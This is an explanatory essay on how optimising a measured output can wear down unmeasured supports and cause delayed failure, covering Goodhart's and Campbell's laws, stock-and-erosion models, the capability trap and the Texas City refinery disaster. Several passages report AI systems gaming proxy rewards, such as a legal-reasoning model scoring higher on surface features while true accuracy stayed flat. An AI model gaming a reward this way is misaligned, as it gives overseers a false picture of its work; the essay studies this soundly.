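# Delayed failure when optimising a metric wears down the unmeasured conditions that support it

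## What the pattern is and how to recognise it

An organisation can raise a measured output for years while wearing down something unmeasured that the output depends on, such as the soil under a crop, the upkeep of a machine or the skill of a workforce. Eventually the output falls. By then, the decision that caused the fall may be many years old, and the people who made it may have left. The best-known candidate cases come from forestry, farming, schools and industrial maintenance, and people now have the same worry about workplaces that rely on AI.

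A hypothetical workshop that makes steel brackets illustrates the pattern. Each week its machines spend 36 hours in production and 4 being serviced. At 100 brackets an hour, they make 3,600 brackets a week. The owner starts paying the foreman a bonus based on weekly output, so the foreman cancels the servicing and runs the machines for all 40 hours. Output rises to 4,000 that same week, an 11% gain. For months nothing bad happens, because the bearings wear slowly. Then the machines begin to jam. Weekly output falls back to 3,600 after a year and to 3,000 after eighteen months.

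Weekly output is the *metric*, the measured quantity that people (or an automated system) are rewarded for increasing. It is also a *proxy*, because it stands in for something the owner wants but can't easily measure, a business that makes money for decades. The condition of the machines is a *support*, an unmeasured condition that the metric depends on. It is also a *stock*, a quantity that builds up and drains over time, like water in a tank, and so cannot change at once when effort changes. *Erosion* is the decline of a support when less goes into it than it loses. In the workshop, it began the week the servicing stopped. The *lag*, one year in this case, is the time between the start of erosion and the fall of the metric below its earlier level. The first jams came sooner, but output stayed above the old routine's 3,600 brackets a week until the end of that year.

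The foreman could extend that year by adding overtime shifts, which would bring the bracket count back up while the machines went on wearing. This is *masking*, which means keeping the metric up with a substitute input while the support declines. A *withdrawal test* would expose it by removing the substitute for a time to see how well the system performs. Here, the foreman would cancel overtime for a fortnight and count the brackets. There may also be a *tipping threshold*, a level of support below which the usual response to a shortfall makes the decline worse. If the foreman responds to a bad week by running the machines longer, the threshold is the level of wear at which the extra hours lose more output to breakdowns than they add.

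### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two well-known laws describe related patterns, the first of which comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Goodhart's own account, reposted on a central banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), describes how each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the one for the target measure had broken down worst. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that any regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no theory.

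The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", appears in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, credit Keith Hoskin with the reformulation and Strathern with popularising it.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell seems to have reached the same idea slightly before Goodhart. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more a society relies on a number for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to track. A version of the paper was presented at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974, a year before Goodhart's remark. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim,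 2020) treats the two as independent discoveries, with Campbell's first.

One of Campbell's examples was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes a force solves. Some forces under pressure to raise it delayed recording complaints until they had solved them. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of unsolved burglaries, and the sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed many of those confessions were false.

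In that story, the clearance rate stays high while justice suffers. Cases of Goodhart's law usually go this way. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a language model trained on legal reasoning with a proxy reward for surface features such as citations and legal phrasing. Over roughly 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from -0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward, which depended on getting the law right, stayed around zero. Anyone watching only the proxy would have seen steady success throughout training.

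In delayed failure, the bracket count itself eventually falls, because the conditions that produced the brackets are gone. An owner who cared only about the count would have no complaint about the usual case, but would still lose from delayed failure. The two can occur together if the goal suffers early and the metric falls years later.

### What the formal accounts leave out

Mathematical treatments of Goodhart's law are fairly recent, and the simplest starts from one line. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write the metric M as the goal G plus an error ξ:

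M = G + ξ

Optimising a metric M can be modelled as selecting the top-scoring fraction of a large pool of options, such as research papers, business plans or possible settings of a neural network. Selecting a smaller fraction puts more pressure on the metric. How good the selected options are on G then depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur.

If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the goal keeps improving as the slice gets thinner, although the correlation between M and G inside the slice shrinks very slowly towards zero. If the goal has a ceiling and the error follows an exponential distribution, which has a somewhat thicker tail, the goal improves and then levels off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak version of the law, in which more optimisation is useless. In the strong version, where more optimisation does harm, the goal has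 a ceiling and the error follows a power law, which makes extreme values far more common. The goal then improves at first, but later declines until it is no better than a random pick would have given.

An option with a poor goal value needs a bigger error to get into the top slice. When errors follow a power law, the bigger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it. So the poor options that get in tend to score higher on M than the good ones, and selecting harder on M favours them.

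El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when a metric's errors are thick-tailed, even a correlation of 0.9 with the goal can justify narrowing the options no further than the top 49%. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely picking the top 1% takes a correlation of 0.99995.

These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped that assumption and redefined the categories. They call the law weak when the expected goal stays short of its maximum, strong when it falls to its minimum, and "benign" when the metric stops being informative at the extreme but the goal reaches its maximum anyway. The 2024 paper had defined the strong version by a negative correlation among the top scorers. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, with a thick-tailed error that depended on the goal, the expected goal fell to zero, and it fell faster when the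 tail was thinner. The outcome therefore depends on how the error is related to the goal as well as on how thick the tail is.

None of these theorems includes time. Each option has fixed scores M and G, and M rises by construction as the slice gets thinner. Such a model therefore cannot produce a metric that rises for a year and then drops below where it started.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) optimised agents for proxy rewards in small simulated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. The resulting curve is easy to mistake for the workshop's, but its horizontal axis is optimisation pressure, not months, and the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) considers the agent's capability instead of optimisation pressure. A capable enough agent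 maximising a proxy ends up doing worse than one acting on no information, unless the designer has specified the proxy in astronomical detail, whereas an agent with suitably limited capabilities can improve on the present level.

Some of this literature comes closer to including time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add a toy recommender system that shows a user content over 100 rounds, and the user's taste drifts towards whatever the system has already shown. The metric used to choose between algorithms underestimates this drift. The algorithm that scored highest on the metric, with 61,099, scored 986 on the true goal, while the best available algorithm would have scored 56,539 on that goal. However, the choice is based on a single total for each run, so there is no early success followed by a late fall. In *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), someone fits a prediction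 model to clean data, and people later manipulate what they feed into it, at a known cost. Their behaviour changes over time, but no stock runs down.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) probably contains the closest match to delayed failure. It sorts failures by mechanism. Selecting on a noisy metric also selects for noise (regressional). Extreme values of the metric may lie where the old relationship no longer holds (extremal). Acting on the system may change the relationship (causal), or other people with other goals may exploit the metric (adversarial). The paper's example of causal failure is a planner who sites windmills using a model of wind speed and builds so many that they slow the wind. This would be delayed failure if the wind weakened over ten years and nobody kept measuring it.

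*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models how an economy's capital changes over time. Capital grows by output minus consumption, depreciation, and a further drain from AI agents that pursue measured proxies. Measured GDP soars while this drain erodes capital. The model has the right structure for delayed failure, but it is a set of equations, not evidence that any real economy behaves this way.

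### Four conditions

Plenty of outputs rise and later fall for ordinary reasons. A case counts as delayed failure only if all of these hold:

1. People or systems were under pressure to raise the metric, through pay, targets, rankings or a training signal.
2. The metric depended on a support that nobody tracked.
3. The pressure on the metric caused the support to erode.
4. The lag was long enough to hide the link between the decision and the fall.

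The conditions that support a metric rarely go unmeasured by accident. In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott calls a society or landscape "legible" when officials have simplified and standardised it enough to record, compare and control it from the centre. Permanent surnames made people legible to tax collectors, and German scientific forestry did the same for timber. Such records tend to leave out the supporting conditions. Scott gives the example of a work-to-rule strike, in which staff nearly halt production by following the official rules exactly. Production normally depends on improvised fixes that appear in no rulebook, and managers can cut the time for them without seeing any figure change.

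The causal condition is the hardest to establish because showing that the pressure wore down the support requires a record of the support that starts before the pressure does, and usually nobody kept one. Investigators have to reconstruct it from repair invoices or stored soil samples, or compare the failed site with similar sites that had no such target.

How long the lag must be to count as this pattern is a matter of judgement. If a machine jams the morning after a skipped service, the lag is too short, because the foreman learns to service the machine. A reasonable test is whether the person who made the decision had already received a reward for it, say a bonus or a promotion, before the damage showed.

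### Rival explanations

Even a case that appears to meet all four conditions may have another cause, and there are at least four to rule out.

The most obvious alternative explanation is an outside shock. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* lists the Texas power failure of 2021 among its real-world parallels because the energy market had put no price on physical resilience. But the grid failed during extreme weather, and a grid that was never built for such weather would fail in the same way without any erosion. Shock and erosion can also combine, when a worn system fails under a strain that a sound one would have survived. Comparing targeted measures with others hit by the same shock helps separate the two causes. Goodhart faced this problem in 1975, since the oil shock and the inflation of 1973-74 could have upset the monetary relationships on their own. The targeted measures did worst even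 though the same shocks had hit every measure, which suggests that targeting contributed.

Bad siting means that the place was unsuitable from the start. A plantation on poor ground or a workshop in a damp building may do well for a while and then fail under any management. If the same practice sustains output on good sites well past the point where the original site failed, the site is the more likely cause.

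Coincidence is hard to rule out because people tend to write up failures. Workshops that skipped servicing for ten years and came to no harm don't become case studies, so a collection of case studies is weak evidence of how often neglect leads to a decline. Estimating that requires counting every workshop that cut its servicing, including those where nothing went wrong. A single bad year after a record one is also weak evidence that neglect caused the decline, since an exceptional year is usually partly due to luck.

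Finally, the output may never have needed the support. If a workshop buys a grinding machine, its staff may forget how to file by hand, as the theory predicts, but still make as many brackets. If output later falls for some other reason, people may wrongly blame the lost skill. The most direct check is to restore the support, which in the foreman's case means resuming servicing, and see whether output recovers. A recovery is good evidence that the machines' condition mattered. If output stays down, the missed servicing may still be the cause, because resuming it does not mend a cracked frame.

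## Why output rises before it falls: the arithmetic of a slowly eroding stock

The foreman could change the production hours overnight, but the condition of the machines is a stock, so it could only change gradually. That difference is enough to make output rise and later fall, even if nobody makes a second mistake.

In *Making the Numbers?*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson (2014) built a small model of this pattern to settle a disagreement about companies that cut long-term investment to hit earnings targets. Strategy researchers tended to blame these cuts for industrial decline, while most large accounting studies found that firms that hit their targets did better. The paper's answer relies partly on a tipping threshold and a rule for how managers react to shortfalls. The delay follows from two equations, without the threshold or the rule.

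### The model

The support in the model is "capability", C, which could be well-kept equipment, a trained workforce or a good reputation. A firm has a fixed number of working hours, H. It spends a share u of them on output and the rest on keeping up its capability, which changes at the rate

dC/dt = ρH(1 − u) − C/τ

The first term is what upkeep adds, where ρ is how much an hour of upkeep achieves. The second is erosion, and τ (tau) is the average life of capability. If τ is 10 years, about a tenth of capability erodes each year, and without upkeep about 37% would remain after a decade.

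Output R depends on both capability and current effort:

R = C¹⁻ᵇ × (uH)ᵇ

Here b is a number between 0 and 1. Spending 1% more hours on output raises R by about b%, while 1% more capability raises it by about (1 − b)%. So 1 − b measures how much output depends on the support. When b is close to 1, the support hardly matters, as with the staff who forgot how to file by hand but still made just as many brackets.

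If the firm holds u constant, capability eventually settles where upkeep replaces erosion, at C = ρτH(1 − u). Long-run output is then proportional to uᵇ(1 − u)¹⁻ᵇ. Moving a little more effort to output raises the first factor at a proportional rate of b/u and lowers the second at (1 − b)/(1 − u). These rates are equal at u = b, so the best steady share, u*, is b. In an earlier working paper also called *Making the Numbers?*, Repenning and Henderson (2010) let the exponents on capability and effort, α and β, sum to a value other than one. The best share is then β/(α + β).

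Neither formula contains τ, so the best steady split does not depend on how long the support lasts, but τ determines how long a bad split can go unnoticed.

### Better before worse

Suppose the firm starts at the best share, u₀, and moves to a higher one, u₁. Capability has not yet changed, so output jumps by a factor of (u₁/u₀)ᵇ. Capability then drifts down towards a fraction k = (1 − u₁)/(1 − u₀) of its old level:

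C(t)/C(0) = k + (1 − k) × exp(−t/τ)

Output falls as the stock erodes. Since u₀ was the best steady share, output must end up lower than it began. Rahmandad and colleagues call this path "better before worse".

If b = 0.5, τ = 10 years and u rises from 0.5 to 0.7, output immediately rises by a factor of √(0.7/0.5) = √1.4, or about 18%. Upkeep falls from 50% of the firm's hours to 30%, so capability declines toward 60% of its old level. Output returns to its starting level when 1.4 times relative capability equals 1, at which point capability is down 29%. Solving 0.6 + 0.4 × exp(−t/10) = 1/1.4 gives t = 10 × ln 3.5, or about 12.5 years. In the long run, output settles at √(1.4 × 0.6) = 0.917 of its old level, a fall of about 8%.

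| Years after the shift | Capability (start = 100) | Output (old level = 100) | Cumulative gain, in years of old output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 118.3 | 0 |
| 5 | 84 | 108.6 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 75 | 102.3 | 0.92 |
| 12.5 | 71 | 100.0 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 65 | 95.7 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 62 | 93.2 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 61 | 92.2 | −0.55 |

By the time output is back at its old level, the firm has gained almost a year's worth of extra production. Later losses don't cancel that gain until about year 33, so anyone who judged the decision by total output to date would approve of it for three decades.

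Output starts falling right after the jump, but never by more than about 2% a year. If unrelated improvements in tools or methods were adding 2% a year, measured output would never fall. The firm would end up 8% below where it could have been, and only a comparison with a similar firm would reveal the gap.

During repair, output instead falls before it rises, a pattern the paper calls "worse before better". If the firm returns to u = 0.5 after capability has settled at its lower level, output drops at once from 92 to 77 and takes about nine years to return to 92. The manager who fixes the problem therefore has worse figures than the one who caused it. As Rahmandad and colleagues point out, a shareholder who sees only the drop can't easily tell whether it reflects investment or incompetence.

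### How long the lag lasts

When b is 0.5 and the firm starts from the best share, the lag works out at

lag = τ × ln(2u/(2u − 1))

where u is the new share. The lag is proportional to τ. For the same shift from 0.5 to 0.7, a support with an average life of one year would give the game away after 15 months, while one with a life of fifty years would hide the loss for 63. Long-lived supports therefore hide their erosion longest.

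The size of the shift matters too. These figures are for τ = 10 years and a starting share of 0.5:

| New output share | Immediate gain | Lag in years | Long-run loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 4.9% | 24.0 | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 9.5% | 17.9 | 2.0% |
| 0.7 | 18.3% | 12.5 | 8.3% |
| 0.8 | 26.5% | 9.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 34.2% | 8.1 | 40% |

Small shifts stay hidden longest, but they do little harm, and a loss of half a percent of output is probably not worth investigating. Larger shifts shorten the lag surprisingly little. Going to 0.9 instead of 0.7 makes the eventual loss nearly five times as large, but the firm's output still stays above the old level for eight years.

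The starting point makes a bigger difference. If a firm has settled at u = 0.7 and moves to 0.8, its output rises only 6.9%, returns to its original level in under five years and ends up 12.7% below it. If a firm has been doing too much upkeep, at u = 0.3, and moves to 0.5, its output can jump 29%, decline for years and still settle 9% above its original level. A long decline from a peak is therefore weak evidence of a bad decision, unless output also falls below its level before the change.

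### When running a support down is rational

The 33-year break-even point is calculated as if a bracket made in 2050 were worth as much as one made now. Most owners value the earlier bracket more, and economists represent this preference with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses value for each year of waiting. In the worked example, an owner with a discount rate above roughly 4.2% a year, which is modest for a private business, does better by moving to 0.7 permanently than by staying at 0.5.

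An appendix to the 2014 paper works out the best policy with discounting. For any given level of capability, it multiplies the share of effort going to output by (1 + rτ), where r is the discount rate. Once capability has settled, that implies a steady share of

u = b(1 + rτ)/(1 + brτ)

With b = 0.5 and a 5% discount rate, the best steady share is 0.52 for a support that lasts two years, 0.6 for one that lasts ten, and 0.78 for one that lasts fifty. An owner who discounts the future therefore has the most reason to run down the supports whose erosion takes longest to show. At a discount rate of 13.3%, the worked example's share of 0.7 is the best steady share. The best way to reach it would involve even less upkeep at first, with none at all for the first year and a half.

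A fixed end date has a similar effect. Extra capability keeps its value to the planner while the time remaining is well above τ(1 − b), which is five years in the example. After that, its value falls faster and faster until it reaches zero at the end date. A workshop that is going to scrap its machines next spring, for example, would be wasting effort if it serviced them in March. Some declines that look like delayed failure are therefore planned.

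The argument depends on whose discount rate and whose end date go into the calculation. A foreman who expects a promotion in two years has a shorter horizon than the workshop. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes this mismatch for expertise in companies that adopt AI. The manager decides at a personal discount rate, while the organisation bears the loss over a horizon set by the careers of its senior staff, and no management account records it. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a related trade-off when workers delegate tasks to AI.

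Rational depletion also requires knowledge that the decision-maker may not have. Deliberately choosing 0.6 over 0.7 requires estimates of b and τ, and Rahmandad and colleagues assume that firms can't easily measure capability or its effect on performance. An owner who overestimates τ will choose too high a share. At a 5% discount rate, an owner who believes that a ten-year support will last twenty years chooses 0.67 instead of 0.6. The case for rational depletion is sound, but it best fits owners who know roughly how much of the support is left and will bear the loss themselves. If nobody tracked the support, a claim that the decline was a calculated choice deserves some suspicion.

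### Neglect without a delay

Neglected things also decline in a well-known AI safety result, but for a different reason. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) imagine a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose reward includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and score higher, so it would not have finished optimising.

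The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, and the person values the sum of the attributes themselves. Suppose all four start at 5 and none can go below zero. A system rewarded for revenue and engagement raises each of those to 7.07 and lets the other two fall to zero. The rewarded sum rises from 10 to 14.1, while the sum of all four falls from 20 to 14.1.

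Reaching the minimum need not be a disaster, but a second theorem shows that continued optimisation of any incomplete reward can push the person's utility below any given level under two conditions. Trading one attribute for another must eventually stop being worthwhile, and at least one attribute missing from the reward must be able to fall far enough.

As in the usual cases of Goodhart's law, though, the robot's reward never drops, because ad revenue in the example doesn't depend on content diversity. The paper uses time only to track how far the optimisation has got. In the stock model, output falls because the neglected support was helping to produce it. The recommender would become a case of delayed failure if bored users left over three years and ad revenue fell as a result.

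Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's two main remedies are to stop the robot from changing the missing attributes, or to have the person check the world regularly and rewrite the reward around whatever currently matters most. Both are harder to apply when a support is untracked. The second assumes that the person can see every attribute at each check, but an owner who could do that would already know about the bearings.

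Adding the support to the metric may not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which a proxy can lead to catastrophe when an agent optimises it hard enough, even if the proxy responds to every attribute a person values but still differs from the person's true values.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies the opposite mistake, in which the designer rewards a means as if it were the goal. Its simplest example has a goal state with a large reward, a stepping stone with a reward of −1 per step, and a waiting state that the agent must pass through after each success. Suppose the goal's reward is 1,000 and the wait averages 100 steps. Repeating the cycle then earns an average of about 10 per step. If the designer mistakenly gives the stepping stone a reward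 of 50, a twentieth of the goal's, the agent maximises its reward by staying there permanently, although the true reward is −1 per step. The equivalent in the workshop would be a foreman who gets a large bonus for servicing hours and so keeps the machines constantly under service.

### Where the model is too simple

*Making the Numbers?* is a theoretical paper, and it leaves open how far real companies fit its model. In the accounting research it cites, one study found that firms that cut research or overheads to raise income went on to earn better returns on assets, while another found that firms that narrowly beat forecasts through manipulation had lower returns over time. The model is compatible with either result, depending on how long researchers follow the firms and whether the firms were already overspending on upkeep. It is therefore useful for explaining a delay, but it predicts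 one poorly without separate estimates of b and τ.

The model also has only one support, while a real workshop depends on bearings, electrical wiring and the judgement of its senior fitter, each with its own average life. The shortest-lived may fail first and serve as a warning. But if repairing it restores output, the owner may take the recovery as proof that everything is fine while the longer-lived supports keep eroding.

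Smooth decay is another simplification. In the model, output starts to fall at once, whereas the workshop's output held steady for months and then dropped when the machines jammed. The model also assumes a fixed rate of erosion, although its authors acknowledge earlier work suggesting that managers may influence it. Machines that run 40 hours a week instead of 36 probably wear faster, which would shorten the lag.

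In the worked example, an hour of upkeep also adds the same amount to a badly eroded stock as to a sound one, which is why capability settles at 60% instead of disappearing. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) drops this assumption for people who use AI tools. In its model, people build capability by exploring problems themselves, and they build it slowly when they have little to start with. If AI assistance replaces enough of that exploration, capability eventually falls to zero, although users may finish tasks faster in the meantime.

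Finally, nobody in the worked example adapts. An owner who noticed the slide in year five might restore some of the upkeep and limit the damage, but adapting can also make things worse. *Capability Erosion Dynamics* (Rahmandad and Repenning, 2016) studies two software organisations and uses a simulation to explain how their capabilities could diverge despite similar settings. In the simulation, well-meaning managers look for the best workload by making small changes and watching the results, and end up overloading their staff. The worked example suggests why this search misleads them. A manager who tries an output share of 0.55 sees a gain of almost 5% straight away, and so has good reason to try 0.6 next.

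## How cutting maintenance to meet targets feeds on itself

In the worked example, the firm changed its split of hours only once. Managers who see output slipping usually react, often by cutting upkeep time further. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, call the result the "capability trap". They had spent a decade studying improvement programmes in industries from semiconductors to oil to find out why most failed even when the methods were sound.

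### Four feedback loops

Suppose the workshop's owner wants 4,000 brackets a week and the machines are making 3,600. The foreman can get people to work longer or faster, which Repenning and Sterman call the *work harder* loop. The shortfall creates pressure to work more hours, and the extra hours shrink the shortfall. The foreman can also improve the machines, which is the *work smarter* loop. An hour of overtime adds only that hour's brackets, while a better bearing raises the output of every later hour. But improvements take time (a few months in a simple machine shop, several years in product development), and some of them fail.

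Both loops draw on the same working hours. Once people have given up their breaks and worked all the overtime they can, any further production time has to come out of servicing, training and problem-solving. This is the *shortcuts* loop, and it raises output immediately because the machines take months to wear. The *reinvestment* loop is slower. Less upkeep makes the machines worse, so output falls short of the target again, and the foreman takes more hours from upkeep to close the gap. The same loop can also help the firm, when better machines free up hours for further improvement.

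In practice this feedback loop more often does harm, and Landry and Sterman explain why in *The Capability Trap*. Extra production time necessarily leaves less time for upkeep, but when better machines free up hours, managers must choose to spend them on upkeep, and they may cut staff or raise the target instead. Landry and Sterman also warn that not every downward spiral is a capability trap. For example, a power company may raise its prices as customers leave, and so lose more customers, even though it has maintained its equipment well.

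### Why managers learn the wrong lesson

Repenning and Sterman argue that going through this cycle repeatedly tends to teach managers the wrong lesson. When a machine operator turns out a lot of defects, managers blame the operator because the operator is right there, while the real cause may be a servicing procedure that someone changed a year ago.

Repenning and Sterman's example starts with a shortfall of six productive hours per person per week. Managers assume that people are slacking and pressure them to work harder. Staff take two hours from breaks and web browsing, and four from training, experiments and process improvement. The managers see the extra output from all six hours but not the four hours lost from improvement. They credit all six hours to greater effort, three times the true figure, and conclude that people really had been slacking. Repenning and Sterman call this the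 *self-confirming attribution error*. When output falls again months later, the managers remember that pressure worked last time.

Staff make the error worse by hiding problems. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone concealed defects, hoping someone else's would be found first. Managers who discovered shortcuts took them as proof that staff needed closer monitoring, and the monitoring took up more time. Companies also promoted people who rescued failing projects, so senior management gradually filled with people who were good at handling emergencies.

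The six-hour example is hypothetical, and the researchers built their theory from the same companies it describes. Stronger evidence comes from companies that restored the maintenance they had cut.

In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont compared its maintenance with that of the industry's best performers. It was spending 10–30% more per dollar of plant value, yet its uptime was 10–15% lower. Cuts to maintenance budgets can explain both differences. A chemical plant has to repair critical equipment when it breaks, so a maintenance manager with a smaller budget can only cut planned work. Breakdowns then become more frequent, take mechanics away from the remaining planned work, and cost more to fix.

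Du Pont taught its staff about the trap with a role-playing game and moved mechanics back to planned work. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that hadn't. BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began a similar programme in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58. The Du Pont comparison was not randomised, and better-run plants may have adopted the programme sooner. Still, one would expect these results if the missing upkeep had been causing the breakdowns.

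### The tipping threshold

Whether a shortfall corrects itself or grows depends on how strongly managers react to it. Rahmandad and colleagues add a rule for this to the stock model. Managers start from the best steady output share, u*. They raise it when revenue is below target and lower it when capability is below its best level, C*:

u = u* × (R/R*)⁻ᵞ × (C/C*)¹⁻ᵇᵞ

Here R is the revenue that the normal split of hours would bring in, R* is the target, and u can't exceed 1. The number γ (gamma) measures how much managers care about hitting the target. At γ = 0 they look only at capability, and at γ = 1/b they move enough hours to make up the whole shortfall.

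If worn capability is the only problem, R/R* equals (C/C*)¹⁻ᵇ. The exponents then add up to 1 − γ, and the rule becomes

u = u* × (C/C*)¹⁻ᵞ

When γ is above 1, a fall in capability raises u, so managers cut upkeep just when the firm needs more of it. When γ is below 1, the fall lowers u and managers put more hours into upkeep, so a tipping threshold can exist only when γ is above 1.

Even then, a small decline corrects itself, because a smaller stock loses less each year and needs less upkeep to hold it steady. With b = 0.5, the rule gives these figures:

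| Capability (best = 100) | Upkeep needed to hold it there (% of hours) | Upkeep chosen, γ = 0.5 | Upkeep chosen, γ = 1.5 | What happens when γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Stays put |
| 80 | 40 | 55 | 44 | Recovers |
| 50 | 25 | 65 | 29 | Recovers |
| 38 | 19 | 69 | 19 | On the threshold |
| 30 | 15 | 73 | 9 | Declines to zero |

A stronger reaction leaves less room for error because it raises the threshold, from 7% of the best capability when γ is 1.25 to 38% when γ is 1.5 and 72% when γ is 1.75.

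Rahmandad and colleagues simulated a firm with γ = 1.5 during a temporary downturn. When the downturn cut revenue by 25%, the firm lost some capability and later regained it. With a 30% cut, capability dropped below the threshold, and the firm kept declining after the downturn had ended. The two cases would have been hard to tell apart from revenue at the start. Because the rule moved hours from upkeep into output, revenue initially fell by only about 7% in the first case and 9% in the second. The difference was clearer in upkeep, which dropped from 50% of hours to 23% in the first case and 15% in the second.

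*Past the Tipping Point* (Repenning, Gonçalves and Black, 2001) reports a similar threshold in a model of a company that launches one product a year. Fixing this year's product takes time away from planning next year's, which then has more faults to fix. The company recovered from a one-off 20% increase in workload but never from a 25% increase. The exact figures depend on the models' assumptions. But if real firms have thresholds like these, coming through one downturn safely is weak evidence that the same tactics will work in a slightly worse one.

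### Why short-termism often does no visible harm

Rahmandad and colleagues cite a 2005 survey by Graham and colleagues in which 78% of executives admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings. This trade-off must not usually end in collapse, because far more companies would be collapsing if it did.

The two accounting studies mentioned earlier differ on how such firms perform afterwards. Gunny (2010) found higher returns on assets, while Bhojraj and colleagues (2009) found lower returns after an initial gain in share price.

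The tipping threshold may reconcile them. A firm well above its threshold can shift hours away from maintenance in a bad quarter and make them up in a good one with little long-run harm, and investors like the steady earnings. But a firm close to its threshold may never recover from doing the same.

Survivorship bias may also make short-termism look safer than it is. Rahmandad and colleagues ran their model 1,000 times for each combination of γ and demand volatility. When demand was volatile and γ was above about 1.5, most firms failed. The survivors were disproportionately firms with long runs of good luck, and they had smooth revenue and above-average returns, so anyone studying only the survivors would conclude that aggressive managers did best.

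This explanation is hard to test, because nobody knows how far the firms were from any threshold. Accounting researchers have a simpler explanation for the good results, which is that managers who hit their targets show investors that they are competent. Short-termism may also be the right policy. Rahmandad's *Why myopic policies persist?* models firms whose profits pay for their future investment. Quick returns give these firms more to invest, and competition can push them to put everything into short-term capability, even if nobody misreads the evidence.

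### The adaptation trap

The capability trap usually starts with a shortfall, but managers can also overload an organisation while everything seems to be going well. Rahmandad and Repenning call this the "adaptation trap" and base the idea on the two software organisations whose managers searched for the best workload in small steps.

Rahmandad's *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, an early version of the study, describes the two cases, Alpha and Beta, which were customer-management products at an IT company with more than 16,000 employees. Beta's releases came out on time and worked well, while Alpha started promisingly and then ran into delays and quality problems.

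Each release built on the code of the previous one, and developers were usually well into the next release when the current one went on sale. A manager who added features to a release could see straight away that the team was producing more. The problems came after the launch, when customers reported bugs and the same developers had to fix them while building on the flawed code. By then, the team could already be committed to more work than it could sustain.

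The study draws on about 90 interviews, so its account of how the work was done is probably reliable. But the researchers picked these products because they had turned out differently, then built a model to explain the difference. The model shows how the trap could arise, but not how common it is.

### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any, and faulty instruments failed to alert them. The liquid overflowed into a vent system from the 1950s that had no flare to burn it off safely. It formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

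The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces the disaster back through more than a decade of spending decisions, first by Amoco, which owned the refinery until its merger with BP, and then by BP:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1992–1999 | Fixed costs fall by 52% and maintenance spending by 41% |
| 1999 | BP tells its refineries to cut cash costs by 25%; Texas City comes close within a year |
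| 2000–2001 | The refinery has more than 80 hydrocarbon leaks |
| 2002 | An internal review blames a decade of maintenance cuts for the refinery's condition |
| March 2004 | A pipe bursts and the fire causes $30 million of damage |
| May and September 2004 | Two accidents kill three workers |
| July 2004 | Managers report a "best ever" injury rate to a senior BP executive |
| Late 2004 | BP orders another 25% cut for 2005, then restores less than half of it |
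| 23 March 2005 | The explosion |

Some of the savings came from cutting training and operator jobs. The Board's chair, Merritt (2007), told Congress that cuts had removed nearly 75% of training positions. In 1999 BP eliminated one of the two control-board operator jobs covering the unit that later exploded and the unit next to it. In 2001 it gave the remaining operator a third unit to watch.

The refinery's bonus scheme gave cost categories a weight of 50% and safety 10%. In 2003–2004 its only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, which mostly reflects everyday accidents such as falls and leaves out deaths. Figures for process safety, the separate discipline of preventing fires, explosions and chemical leaks, were getting worse. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In 2003 the refinery stopped counting the completion of process-safety tasks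 towards bonuses. The completion rate fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004.

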